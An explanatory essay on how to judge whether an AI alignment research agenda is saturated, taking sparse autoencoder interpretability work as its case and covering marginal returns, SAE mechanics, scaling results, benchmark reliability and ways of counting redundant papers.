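# How to tell whether an alignment research agenda is saturated: the case of sparse autoencoders

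## What saturation means and what sparse autoencoders are

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems whose workings nobody fully understands. It has no settled method, so its researchers divide into agendas, which are lines of research whose members share a method and a hope for what it will achieve. An agenda is saturated when further work on it adds little. Anyone deciding which agendas to fund or work on has to judge which ones are saturated.

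Research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a good test case. An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite a language model's internal numbers in a more readable form. The agenda grew fast from 2023. In March 2025, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind moved part of its effort to other research, while other groups carried on, so well-informed people looking at much the same evidence made different choices about what to work on.

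### Average and marginal returns

The marginal return of an agenda is what the next unit of effort adds to its results. The average return is all the results so far divided by all the effort so far. Suppose the first 50 researcher-years yield 40 units of results and the next 50 yield 8. The average return is 48 / 100, or 0.48 units per researcher-year. The recent marginal return is 8 / 50, or 0.16. That is a third of the average and a fifth of the 0.8 units per researcher-year from the first 50.

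An agenda is saturated when its marginal return has fallen far below its earlier level, though effort continues. There is no agreed threshold for "far", but most people would accept a fall to a fifth of the earlier level, and almost nobody would accept a fall to four fifths. The 0.16 describes the last 50 researcher-years, so any verdict about the next researcher-year is a forecast.

The average is a poor warning sign of saturation because it changes slowly. If work in the example continued at 0.16 units a year, the average would take another 300 researcher-years to drop from 0.48 to 0.24. During that time, the agenda's record would still look respectable because of its early results.

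A funder who ranks agendas by their average past output will therefore tend to overfund those whose successes are old. Suppose another agenda has always yielded 0.3 units per researcher-year. Ten new researcher-years would produce 3 units there but only about 1.6 in the saturated agenda, which has the better record. The same ranking can also lead a funder to underfund an agenda that is improving. An agenda that produced 2 units in its first 50 researcher-years and 10 in its next 50 has an average of only 0.12, a quarter of the saturated agenda's, but its recent return of 0.2 is higher than the saturated agenda's. Researchers choosing a project have the same problem and less room to diversify, since one person can seldom work on more than one or two agendas at a time.

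A saturated agenda has not necessarily failed. Returns can fall because the agenda has achieved most of what people hoped for, or because its method cannot get past some obstacle. The sensible response is to use the results in the first case and look for another method in the second. A new idea can also revive an agenda. Whether an agenda is saturated depends on what one takes its purpose to be, so judging SAEs requires some account of what the method does and what people hoped to get from it.

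### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers, and each layer of the model computes new numbers from the previous ones. These numbers are the model's activations. In certain layers, each position in the list is a unit called a neuron.

Researchers can record, silence or stimulate every neuron in a language model, but they have trouble interpreting them because a neuron rarely stands for one thing. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a 2023 lay summary, describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

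In this literature, a feature is a concept or property that the model represents. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a fixed pattern spread across many neurons. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more at nearly right angles. Because the angles are not exact, features interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look faintly active too. This interference matters little if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. For example, if two unrelated features share one neuron, one using its positive values and the other its negative values, and each occurs on one token in a hundred, they occur together and collide on only one token in ten thousand.

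In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions, such as 20 features into 5, and then reconstruct them. A purely linear network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The researchers then added a ReLU function at the output, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This changed nothing while the features were always active. Once the features became sparse, the network began to store more than five, at first in opposed pairs and then in more elaborate geometric arrangements. The result is clean, but it comes from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues openly said they did not know how much of it carries over to real ones.

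### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis holds, each activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, each with some strength. An SAE tries to recover both the directions and the strengths when all it has to go on is the vectors. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a longer list of numbers z, the latents, most of which should be zero:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

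The decoder then adds up directions from a learned dictionary D, one per latent, in the amounts that z specifies:

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' sizes multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. Raising λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the copy less accurate.

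Finding thousands of unknown strengths from a few hundred known numbers becomes possible if we assume that nearly all the strengths are zero. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as compressed sensing and dictionary learning, and they had stronger algorithms than an SAE. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for choosing an SAE anyway. An SAE can handle very large datasets, and a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

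Suppose, for example, that a model packs three features into a layer with two neurons, using directions 120 degrees apart: Arabic script along (1, 0), DNA sequences along (−0.5, 0.87) and legal boilerplate along (−0.5, −0.87). Arabic text at strength 4 produces the activations (4, 0), and DNA at strength 4 produces (−2, 3.46). The first neuron responds to all three features, so it doesn't correspond to any one of them.

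Suppose training has gone well and the SAE's dictionary holds exactly these three directions. The encoder measures how far the activation vector points along each of them, with all offsets at zero. For (4, 0), the measurements are 4, −2 and −2. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the latents are 4, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 0), which is the original vector.

Other latents would give a perfect copy too. The three directions cancel when added together, so raising every latent by the same amount leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and 5, 1, 1 also decodes to (4, 0). It takes the penalty to choose between them. With λ set to 1:

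| Latents (Arabic, DNA, legal) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | (4, 0) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 0, 0 | (4, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5, 0, 0 | (3.5, 0) | 0.25 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The penalty rules out the cluttered answer, as intended, but it also shrinks the latent. The loss is lowest at 3.5 rather than the true 4, because lowering the latent by half a unit reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. An SAE of this type will systematically understate how strongly a feature is present, and several later designs were meant to fix this.

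The example also shows how the encoder fails when features stop being sparse. If Arabic and DNA both occur at strength 4, the activations are (2, 3.46), and the same encoder returns 2, 2, 0. It identifies the right features but gives them half their actual strength.

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is different from recovering a particular hidden structure. People assign meanings afterwards, by looking at the texts on which a latent is active and guessing what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues did this carefully for a few cases. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they set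 that latent to its maximum, the model's predictions shifted towards Arabic characters. Such evidence supports the claim that a latent matches a feature. Without it, a latent should not be called a feature, although many papers, including the one by Bricken and colleagues, call latents "features" from the start.

### The original hope

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition because they wanted to be able to claim that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. They thought the most promising tool for this would be the ability "to identify and enumerate over all features". With a complete inventory of the model's concepts, an inspector could say what is true of every feature or of none. The inspector might also find what they called "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

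For this hope to be realized, the entries on the list must be the model's own concepts, and the list must leave out nothing that matters. Completeness distinguishes it from more modest tools. A researcher who already suspects deception can collect examples of it and train a detector, but a complete list would help someone who does not know what to suspect. Elhage and colleagues also wanted explanations that hold for everything the model might encounter, including inputs unlike its training data, and doubted that understanding a model on one narrow kind of text would provide them.

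They also noted that any model that represents the world will represent deception, just as any well-read person does, so finding a deception feature proves little. They wanted to make the subtler claim that no such feature takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features through which a model computes its output. A full list of features would be a starting point for that claim, but most of the work on circuits would remain.

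Dictionary learning was one of several proposed ways to deal with superposition. Another, which looked cleaner, was to build models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on this before giving up. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose one on-off neuron serves four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one of them, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so ordinary training favours the neuron that fires for two. After this approach failed, much of the hope rested on SAEs.

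### The rise, 2022 to 2024

Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published the first demonstration in December 2022. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes a test on artificial activations built from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions. Somewhat to the team's surprise, the SAE's dictionary came out close to the true directions, and it still did so when it had up to eight times as many entries as there were true features. On a real six-layer language model, the diagnostic plots looked so different from those for the artificial data that the team could not tell whether it had found the features. The team also warned that running the method on the largest models might cost more than training them had. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*,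 from June 2023, reproduced the artificial-data result with public code.

In a later retrospective, one of the report's authors estimated that it had been worth between 0.1 and 4 "counterfactual months of progress" to the agenda, meaning time gained over a world without the report. This is an estimate of marginal return by someone about as well placed to judge as anybody, and its upper end is 40 times its lower end. The retrospective also lists the understated strengths described above among the method's unsolved problems, and adds that the latents SAEs learn are probably too fine-grained.

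Two teams applied the method to language models in autumn 2023. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues first circulated *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024) that September. In a six-layer model, their latents scored substantially higher than the model's neurons on an automated measure of interpretability. They concluded that a scalable method needing no labelled examples can resolve superposition in language models, which is a large conclusion to draw from such a small model.

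In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a smaller model in much more detail. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. To measure how much each SAE captured, they replaced the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and had the model predict text. The SAE with 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, and the largest preserved 94.5%. They also trained a second model from a different random start. The two models' latents matched much more closely than their neurons did, with a median correlation of 0.72 against 0.46, which suggests that the latents are not just accidents of one training run.

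Latents split as the dictionary grew, which complicated the idea of a complete list of features. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text; the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and a larger one had many more. Bricken and colleagues guessed that there was an ideal set of features, which small dictionaries summarise and large ones show in more detail. But they conceded that, on some versions of the theory, the number of features in a model may not be well defined. They thought the remaining work was largely "a difficult engineering and scaling problem", and the big laboratories were good at those. For example, an SAE with a hundred latents per neuron, on just one layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters.

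The laboratories spent 2024 on that problem. In April, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. In May, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use, showing that the method could run at that size. Their largest dictionary had 34 million latents, about 260 times as many as the largest one from the previous October. Only about 12 million of them were alive, meaning they became active at least once over a long stretch of text.

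Those figures come from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2024). Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. They dropped the sparsity penalty and kept only the k largest latents for each token, which also removes the shrinkage in the worked example. Reconstruction error fell smoothly as dictionaries and computing budgets grew, so a laboratory could predict the reconstruction error of a larger SAE.

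Their paper also gives the clearest idea of how far the list was from complete. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. On a measure like the one behind Bricken's 79%, the same SAE scores 98.2%. Gao and colleagues distrust the 98.2% because it compares the SAE with wiping out the activations altogether, which does so much damage at this point in the model that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that error falls more slowly as those dictionaries grow.

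At the end of July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists this work on open models, along with the work on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, as successful scaling of the method. Gemma Scope probably changed more for most researchers than the work on the other two models did. Outsiders had no access to the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4, and training SAEs on a large model was expensive. By the end of 2024, a student with modest hardware could download both a Gemma 2 model and its SAEs and start work the same day.

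## Deciding what counts as a return and checking the agenda's own metrics

Judging whether an agenda is saturated means comparing its returns per unit of effort at two different times. This requires first deciding which work belongs to the agenda, how to count effort, and what counts as a return. Two people can read the same papers and disagree about saturation only because they made these choices differently. It helps to write the choices down before looking at the evidence, because afterwards it is easy to pick the ones that support the answer one already had.

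### The boundary and the unit of effort

Several methods closely related to SAEs have the same aim and work in mostly the same way. A transcoder uses a sparse dictionary to predict the activations leaving one component of a model from the activations entering it, so it describes a step in the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a single state. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for several layers or several models. A team that switches from SAEs to transcoders has left the agenda if the agenda covers only SAEs, but has improved the agenda's method if it also covers these related methods.

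Either boundary is defensible, but the same one has to apply to both effort and results. Someone who credits SAE research with what transcoders achieved must also count the years spent on transcoders. Evidence about SAEs may not hold for related methods. Korznikov and colleagues, whose tests of SAEs are discussed below, did not run them on transcoders or crosscoders and do not claim that their results would carry over. The other tests in this section also cover only ordinary SAEs, so it is better to start with the narrow boundary and then ask whether the wide one would change the verdict.

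The natural unit of effort is the researcher-year, because that is what funders pay for. Nobody publishes counts of researcher-years, so people count papers instead, which is misleading when new tools reduce the work each paper takes. If ready-made SAEs halve the work behind a typical paper, and each paper adds half as much as before, returns per paper halve but returns per researcher-year stay the same.

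Training data is also an input, but to a single SAE, so the returns to data are separate from the returns to research. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. This result doesn't show whether the agenda is saturated, because it doesn't measure what another researcher-year would add. If it lets researchers train SAEs on less data, it might even raise the returns to research, because each experiment would need less compute.

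Even the data curve is flat only for some outcomes. Ghosh and colleagues also measured what share of the latents in an SAE trained on less data had a close counterpart in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the share was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. So 5 million tokens is enough to get a good copy of the activations, but getting a dictionary that another training run would reproduce takes more data.

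### Three outcomes and three verdicts

Reconstruction is the easiest outcome to measure, and judged by it alone, the agenda was not saturated at the end of 2024. Larger SAEs reliably had lower error, and newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of active latents.

If the desired outcome is a useful tool, a return is a downstream task on which SAEs beat the simplest competing method. A downstream task here is one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability. The agenda looks worse by this standard, because SAEs that reconstruct better have not been clearly more useful.

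The third candidate is a full account of the model's features, which was the original hope. Progress towards it is hard to measure because, without a list of a large model's true features, nobody can say what share of them an SAE has found. The best clue is how much worse GPT-4 predicted text when it ran on Gao and colleagues' reconstructed activations. By that measure there is a long way to go, but we can infer little about the marginal return from this, because an agenda can be far from its goal and still be approaching it quickly.

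Usefulness as a tool seems the best basis for a verdict on SAEs, because people can measure it and would want it for its own sake. But most scored tasks start from a known target, such as harmful requests, so a verdict that relies on them could miss the "unknown unknowns" that Elhage and colleagues hoped to find.

Researchers on the agenda have seldom made this choice explicit. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) complain that the field kept adding metrics without saying what objective they served. They propose a one-to-one match between latents and concepts as the objective. From this they derive four requirements (no duplicate latents, no missing concepts, no latents that mix concepts and no dead latents). They add a fifth, that few latents be active at once, so that people can follow the explanations. One might reject this objective, since it is close to the full account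 and does not require usefulness on any task. But it gives reconstruction a clear and modest role as indirect evidence that the dictionary leaves nothing out.

### Five explanations for the same signs

Suppose we have made these choices and find that useful results have stopped improving, negative results are piling up, and some leading researchers have left. Saturation would explain this, but so would at least four other things.

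| Explanation | What has happened | What would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Returns were high and have fallen | Early successes hold up against strong baselines, but recent work adds little on the same tasks |
| Returns that were never there | Early results looked good because the comparisons were weak | Early successes vanish against strong baselines |
| Maturing into a tool | Work on the method slows because the method is good enough | People outside the agenda use it on their own problems and do worse when they switch to a baseline |
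| Faulty measurement | The method may be improving, but the scores cannot show it | Good SAEs and deliberately bad ones get similar scores |
| A lull before a breakthrough | One obstacle is holding everything up | Someone removes an obstacle that researchers had already named, and returns rise when others build on it |

Counting papers or people cannot distinguish a saturated agenda from one that never produced real returns, because the recent marginal return is low in both cases. Researchers have to retest the early successes to tell the two apart. Retesting also shows whether those results are still worth using.

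A lull is the hardest explanation to rule out, because only a later recovery would confirm it. Neural network research went through long lulls before its revival around 2012. Any stalled agenda might be in a lull, so that possibility should count for little unless someone is making progress on a specific obstacle.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, SAEs could be a mature tool for exploring a model and still never have been as good at detection as people claimed. It makes sense to check for faulty measurement first, because much of the evidence for and against the other explanations comes from the agenda's own metrics.

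### Do better scores mean more useful SAEs?

A proxy metric is worth optimising as long as improving it also improves the thing people want. The simplest check is whether newer versions of the method, which do better on the proxy, also do better on a task.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this for eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Their task was probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. They used 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each dataset, they picked the 16 latents whose average activity differed most between the yes and no examples and trained a linear probe on those latents alone. They averaged the scores across datasets and took each design's score at its best sparsity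 setting.

The newer designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. On probing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant and was small compared with the spread in scores. A moderate improvement could easily have gone undetected, because with only eight designs a straight-line trend needs a correlation of about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. All the SAEs also came from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is also a proxy, as Kantamneni and colleagues admit, though a closer one than reconstruction error.

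A broader comparison appeared in March 2025. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, released a suite of eight evaluations, which has since become the standard one:

| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's copy replaces the real activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent lets a language model predict where that latent is active |
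| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, are enough to detect a known concept |
| Feature absorption | Whether other latents have taken over part of the concept that a latent should represent |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about a thing and leave its other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents removes a bias from a classifier |
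| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the latents for one class harms the detection of that class only |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing certain latents removes knowledge of one subject and spares the rest |

Few of these are strictly downstream tasks. Unlearning is one, and removing a bias from a classifier arguably is too. The others mostly test whether a dictionary has properties that interpretability researchers want.

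The team trained and released over 200 SAEs of seven designs, and found that gains on the usual proxy metrics did not reliably bring better practical performance. They did not combine the eight results into one number, because the best SAE varied with the task. This makes returns hard to measure, since whether SAEs improved in a given year can depend on the task, and a researcher who proposes a new design can usually find some evaluation on which it wins.

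### Testing the metrics on SAEs that should fail

Researchers can also check a metric by applying it to something that should score badly. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues ran two such experiments, one with artificial data and one with real language models.

For the first, they built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They favored the SAEs by matching their settings to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. They measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average. They also measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

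In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. Three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, reached an explained variance of roughly 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK, the design Gao and colleagues had used on GPT-4, recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on active latents made training less likely to settle on a different representation of the data.

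Real features vary greatly in how often they occur, so in the second version a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance by capturing those and roughly approximating the rest. Variance explained is therefore almost irrelevant to someone looking for a rare and dangerous feature.

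This test is harder than Conjecture's artificial one from 2022, because it has 32 times as many features as dimensions rather than twice as many. It may also be too hard. It has one active feature for every five dimensions (20 in 100), while the SAEs in the same paper's main comparison on Gemma 2 2B used one active latent for every 14 (160 in 2,304). If real features are that much sparser, recovering them should be easier. But the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did much better than the other three.

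Their second experiment used real activations, for which nobody knows the true features. They trained ordinary SAEs, and alongside them SAEs with one part frozen at random values:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the dictionary directions are random and never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen version, each dictionary direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
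- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that determine when a latent becomes active are random. The thresholds and the dictionary still learn.

If the usual metrics measure whether an SAE has learned meaningful features, the normal SAE should score much higher than the partly frozen versions, but the scores were close. The best partly frozen version scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal SAE, and 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent. It scored slightly higher than the normal SAE, 0.73 against 0.72, on the RAVEL evaluation, which tests causal editing, for example changing the country the model assigns to Paris without changing the language it assigns to the city.

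These headline figures take the best frozen version separately for each metric. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B are less dramatic:

| Metric | Normal | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing with five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
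| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the normal SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen SAE edits as well as the normal one but is clearly worse at probing with five latents, and the frozen-decoder SAE probes fairly well but edits badly. Across all the models and layers they tried, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal and frozen SAEs 30 times on each metric. The normal SAE was significantly better 21 times on single-latent probing, 20 times on editing and all 30 times on explained variance. The abstract's claim that frozen SAEs "match" normal ones is therefore generous.

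The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the limit leaves a lot of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 to a true feature. The editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the result does not depend entirely on the loose limit.

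When normal and frozen SAEs both score near 0.5 on editing, the tie probably means that neither could edit much. The score is the average of two parts, whether the targeted fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing should fail the first part, pass the second and score near 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and on the larger Llama 3 8B model, normal SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing.

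Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of the SAE, but one can also randomize the language model instead. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and then trained ordinary SAEs on their activations. A random model contains no learned concepts for an SAE to find. Yet in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the latents got automated interpretability scores similar to those from the trained model. Scores did fall close to chance in a control where each word got a new random representation every time it appeared.

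The likely reason is that a random network still passes on some information about the current word. A latent that is active on one particular word is easy to describe, so it scores well. Heap and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained model, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models. So the SAEs found something different in the trained model that the interpretability score did not reflect.

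Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check on their one-layer model, and their interpretability scores distinguished the trained model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The metric seems to have worked at the size where researchers first used it and become less reliable at larger sizes. Anyone who adopts a metric from small-scale work should repeat the check at the new scale.

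Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the latents contributing most to the total activity were less interpretable than the others and more often near-duplicates. The usual scores hide this because they average over latents with equal weight, so thousands of interpretable, distinct but minor latents can outweigh the few that contribute most.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Chanin (2026), who had contributed to SAEBench, checked whether its evaluations measure the right thing and whether they are too noisy to guide research. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits six measures of general SAE quality, including sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues instead of the original five.

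He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so that any difference had to be noise. From the spread he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. This threshold was 0.004 for sae-probes with one latent and 0.035 for the original single-latent probing test. The second threshold is slightly larger than the 0.03 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' normal and best frozen SAEs. They averaged over three training runs, which reduces the noise, but the gap is still near the limit of what the test can detect.

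Chanin then scored SAEs at many points during training. Under some settings, the SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. He also trained four slightly different versions of one design, each from three random starts, and checked whether the scores could reliably distinguish the versions. Only 7 of 34 could, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, each random start gave a different winner, so a researcher who trained each version once and published the best would be reporting a winner chosen by chance.

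For his last test, Chanin used artificial data with known features, as Korznikov and colleagues had. Ordinary sparse probing did reasonably well, since SAEs that had recovered the true features more closely tended to score higher. TPP scores at the standard setting were unrelated to how closely an SAE had recovered the true features. On SCR, a perfect SAE that Chanin had built directly from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

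Chanin's audit has limits. The training comparisons all used Gemma 2 2B and three random starts, the minimum for separating real differences from noise. The SCR and TPP failures are bad enough that these limits hardly matter. The figure of 7 out of 34 is less secure, and it applies only to very similar SAEs. When Chanin compared designs that differed a lot, sae-probes separated them well.

### Weak SAEs or weak metrics

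These results could mean either that SAEs learned little or that the metrics don't capture what SAEs learned. The only direct support for the first reading comes from artificial data, where three of four popular designs missed most of the features. On real models, the second reading fits better. A near-tie between a normal SAE and a half-random one is compatible with both readings, but Heap and colleagues' token measure and the five-latent probing scores show that normal SAEs on trained models learn something extra that the headline scores mostly miss. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and explicitly say it is not a verdict on SAEs.

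If SAEs learned little, the true returns were low all along, but if the metrics are weak, the returns are partly unknown. In that case, neither rising nor flat scores should much change anyone's view of whether the agenda is saturated. Weak metrics also lower the returns, because researchers who compare designs using a score that can't distinguish them will spend some of their effort on differences that aren't real and will sometimes discard a real improvement. Better metrics could fix that, so this loss isn't a limit of the method.

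Faulty measurement is probably not the whole explanation, though. If it were, a better metric should have shown steady progress. The closest test of this is the comparison of eight designs by Kantamneni and colleagues, because their datasets became the basis of the most reliable metric in Chanin's audit. They found no clear gain. Their probes used 16 latents, a setting at which the best-scoring of several similar SAEs varied across Chanin's three random starts, so they could have missed a small improvement but probably not a large one.

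## Counting redundant papers

Because the agenda's metrics are unreliable, it helps to have a sign of saturation that does not depend on them. One candidate is how much new papers repeat old ones. In a young agenda, many papers raise a new problem or try a new approach. As the marginal return falls, more papers are likely to just adjust a familiar method. Experienced readers often feel that this is happening, but that is weak evidence, because someone who has read 200 papers will find the next one less surprising whatever it contains. Classifying a sample of papers by fixed rules gives less biased evidence.

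### How to code a sample

1. Pick two periods of equal length and list every paper from each that falls within the agenda's boundary.
2. Draw the same number of papers at random from each list.
3. For each paper, write down the problem it addresses, what it changes and what it found.
4. Mark each entry as new or old, compared with everything on the agenda that came out before that paper.
5. Count the papers in each period that add no new problem, mechanism or finding.

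If the share of such papers has risen a lot, returns have probably fallen.

The list should contain each piece of work once, under the date it first appeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues started their survey with 199 records and merged five pairs that were versions of the same work. They date each study by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 is dated 2025. That is fine for a survey, but in a count of redundant papers it could make an original paper look like a copy of the papers it inspired.

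Their codebook is a good starting point for recording what a paper changes. Its categories include changes to how an SAE allocates its active latents, to the structure of the dictionary, to the training data or objective, and to how the SAE computes its latents. It also has rules for doubtful cases. For example, a paper does not count as changing the design if it only uses someone else's TopK SAE or picks a layer for an application.

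Coders should take a paper's findings from its results, not its abstract, because reviewers reward novelty and nearly every abstract claims it. Ideally, two people would do step 3 separately without seeing the papers' dates, because a coder who expects saturation will tend to find old ideas in recent papers.

### Four kinds of overlap

Papers can overlap for different reasons, and only some of those reasons have much to do with saturation.

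Duplication means repeating earlier work without adding anything, usually because the researchers didn't know about it. This lowers the return per researcher-year, but it may only be a sign that the literature has become too large to follow. In that case, a good survey would help more than leaving the agenda.

Sometimes two teams independently make the same discovery at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton called these cases multiples and argued that they are the normal pattern in science, because many people can make a discovery once the earlier work is in place. A multiple is a good sign that the agenda contains things worth finding, but the second team only made the discovery come slightly sooner or made it more certain. Frequent multiples therefore suggest that an agenda is crowded and that new people would add less to it, even when the ideas are good.

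A replication repeats earlier work to check it. The June 2023 replication of Conjecture's toy-model result established that the result held up, and coders should count that as a finding even though the replication had no new problem or mechanism. A growing share of replications is weak evidence of falling returns and may mean that the field is getting more careful.

That leaves small improvements, where a paper takes a known problem, modifies a known mechanism and reports some gain. The strict rule in step 5 doesn't count these papers as redundant, because each has some finding, but they are worth counting separately. Small improvements can add up to a lot, so they signal falling returns only if the gains shrink or stop showing up outside the proxy metric.

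### Estimating whether the next paper will be new

The share of redundant papers describes work already done, and a funder wants to know about the next paper. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, gives a rough answer. Sort the papers into classes, so that papers with the same problem and the same kind of change share a class. If n is the number of papers in the sample and N₁ is the number of classes with exactly one paper, then:

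chance that the next paper opens a new class ≈ N₁ / n

A paper in the sample is new to someone who has read all the others if it is the only one in its class. That is true of N₁ of the n papers, so N₁ / n is a reasonable guess for the probability that the next paper will be new.

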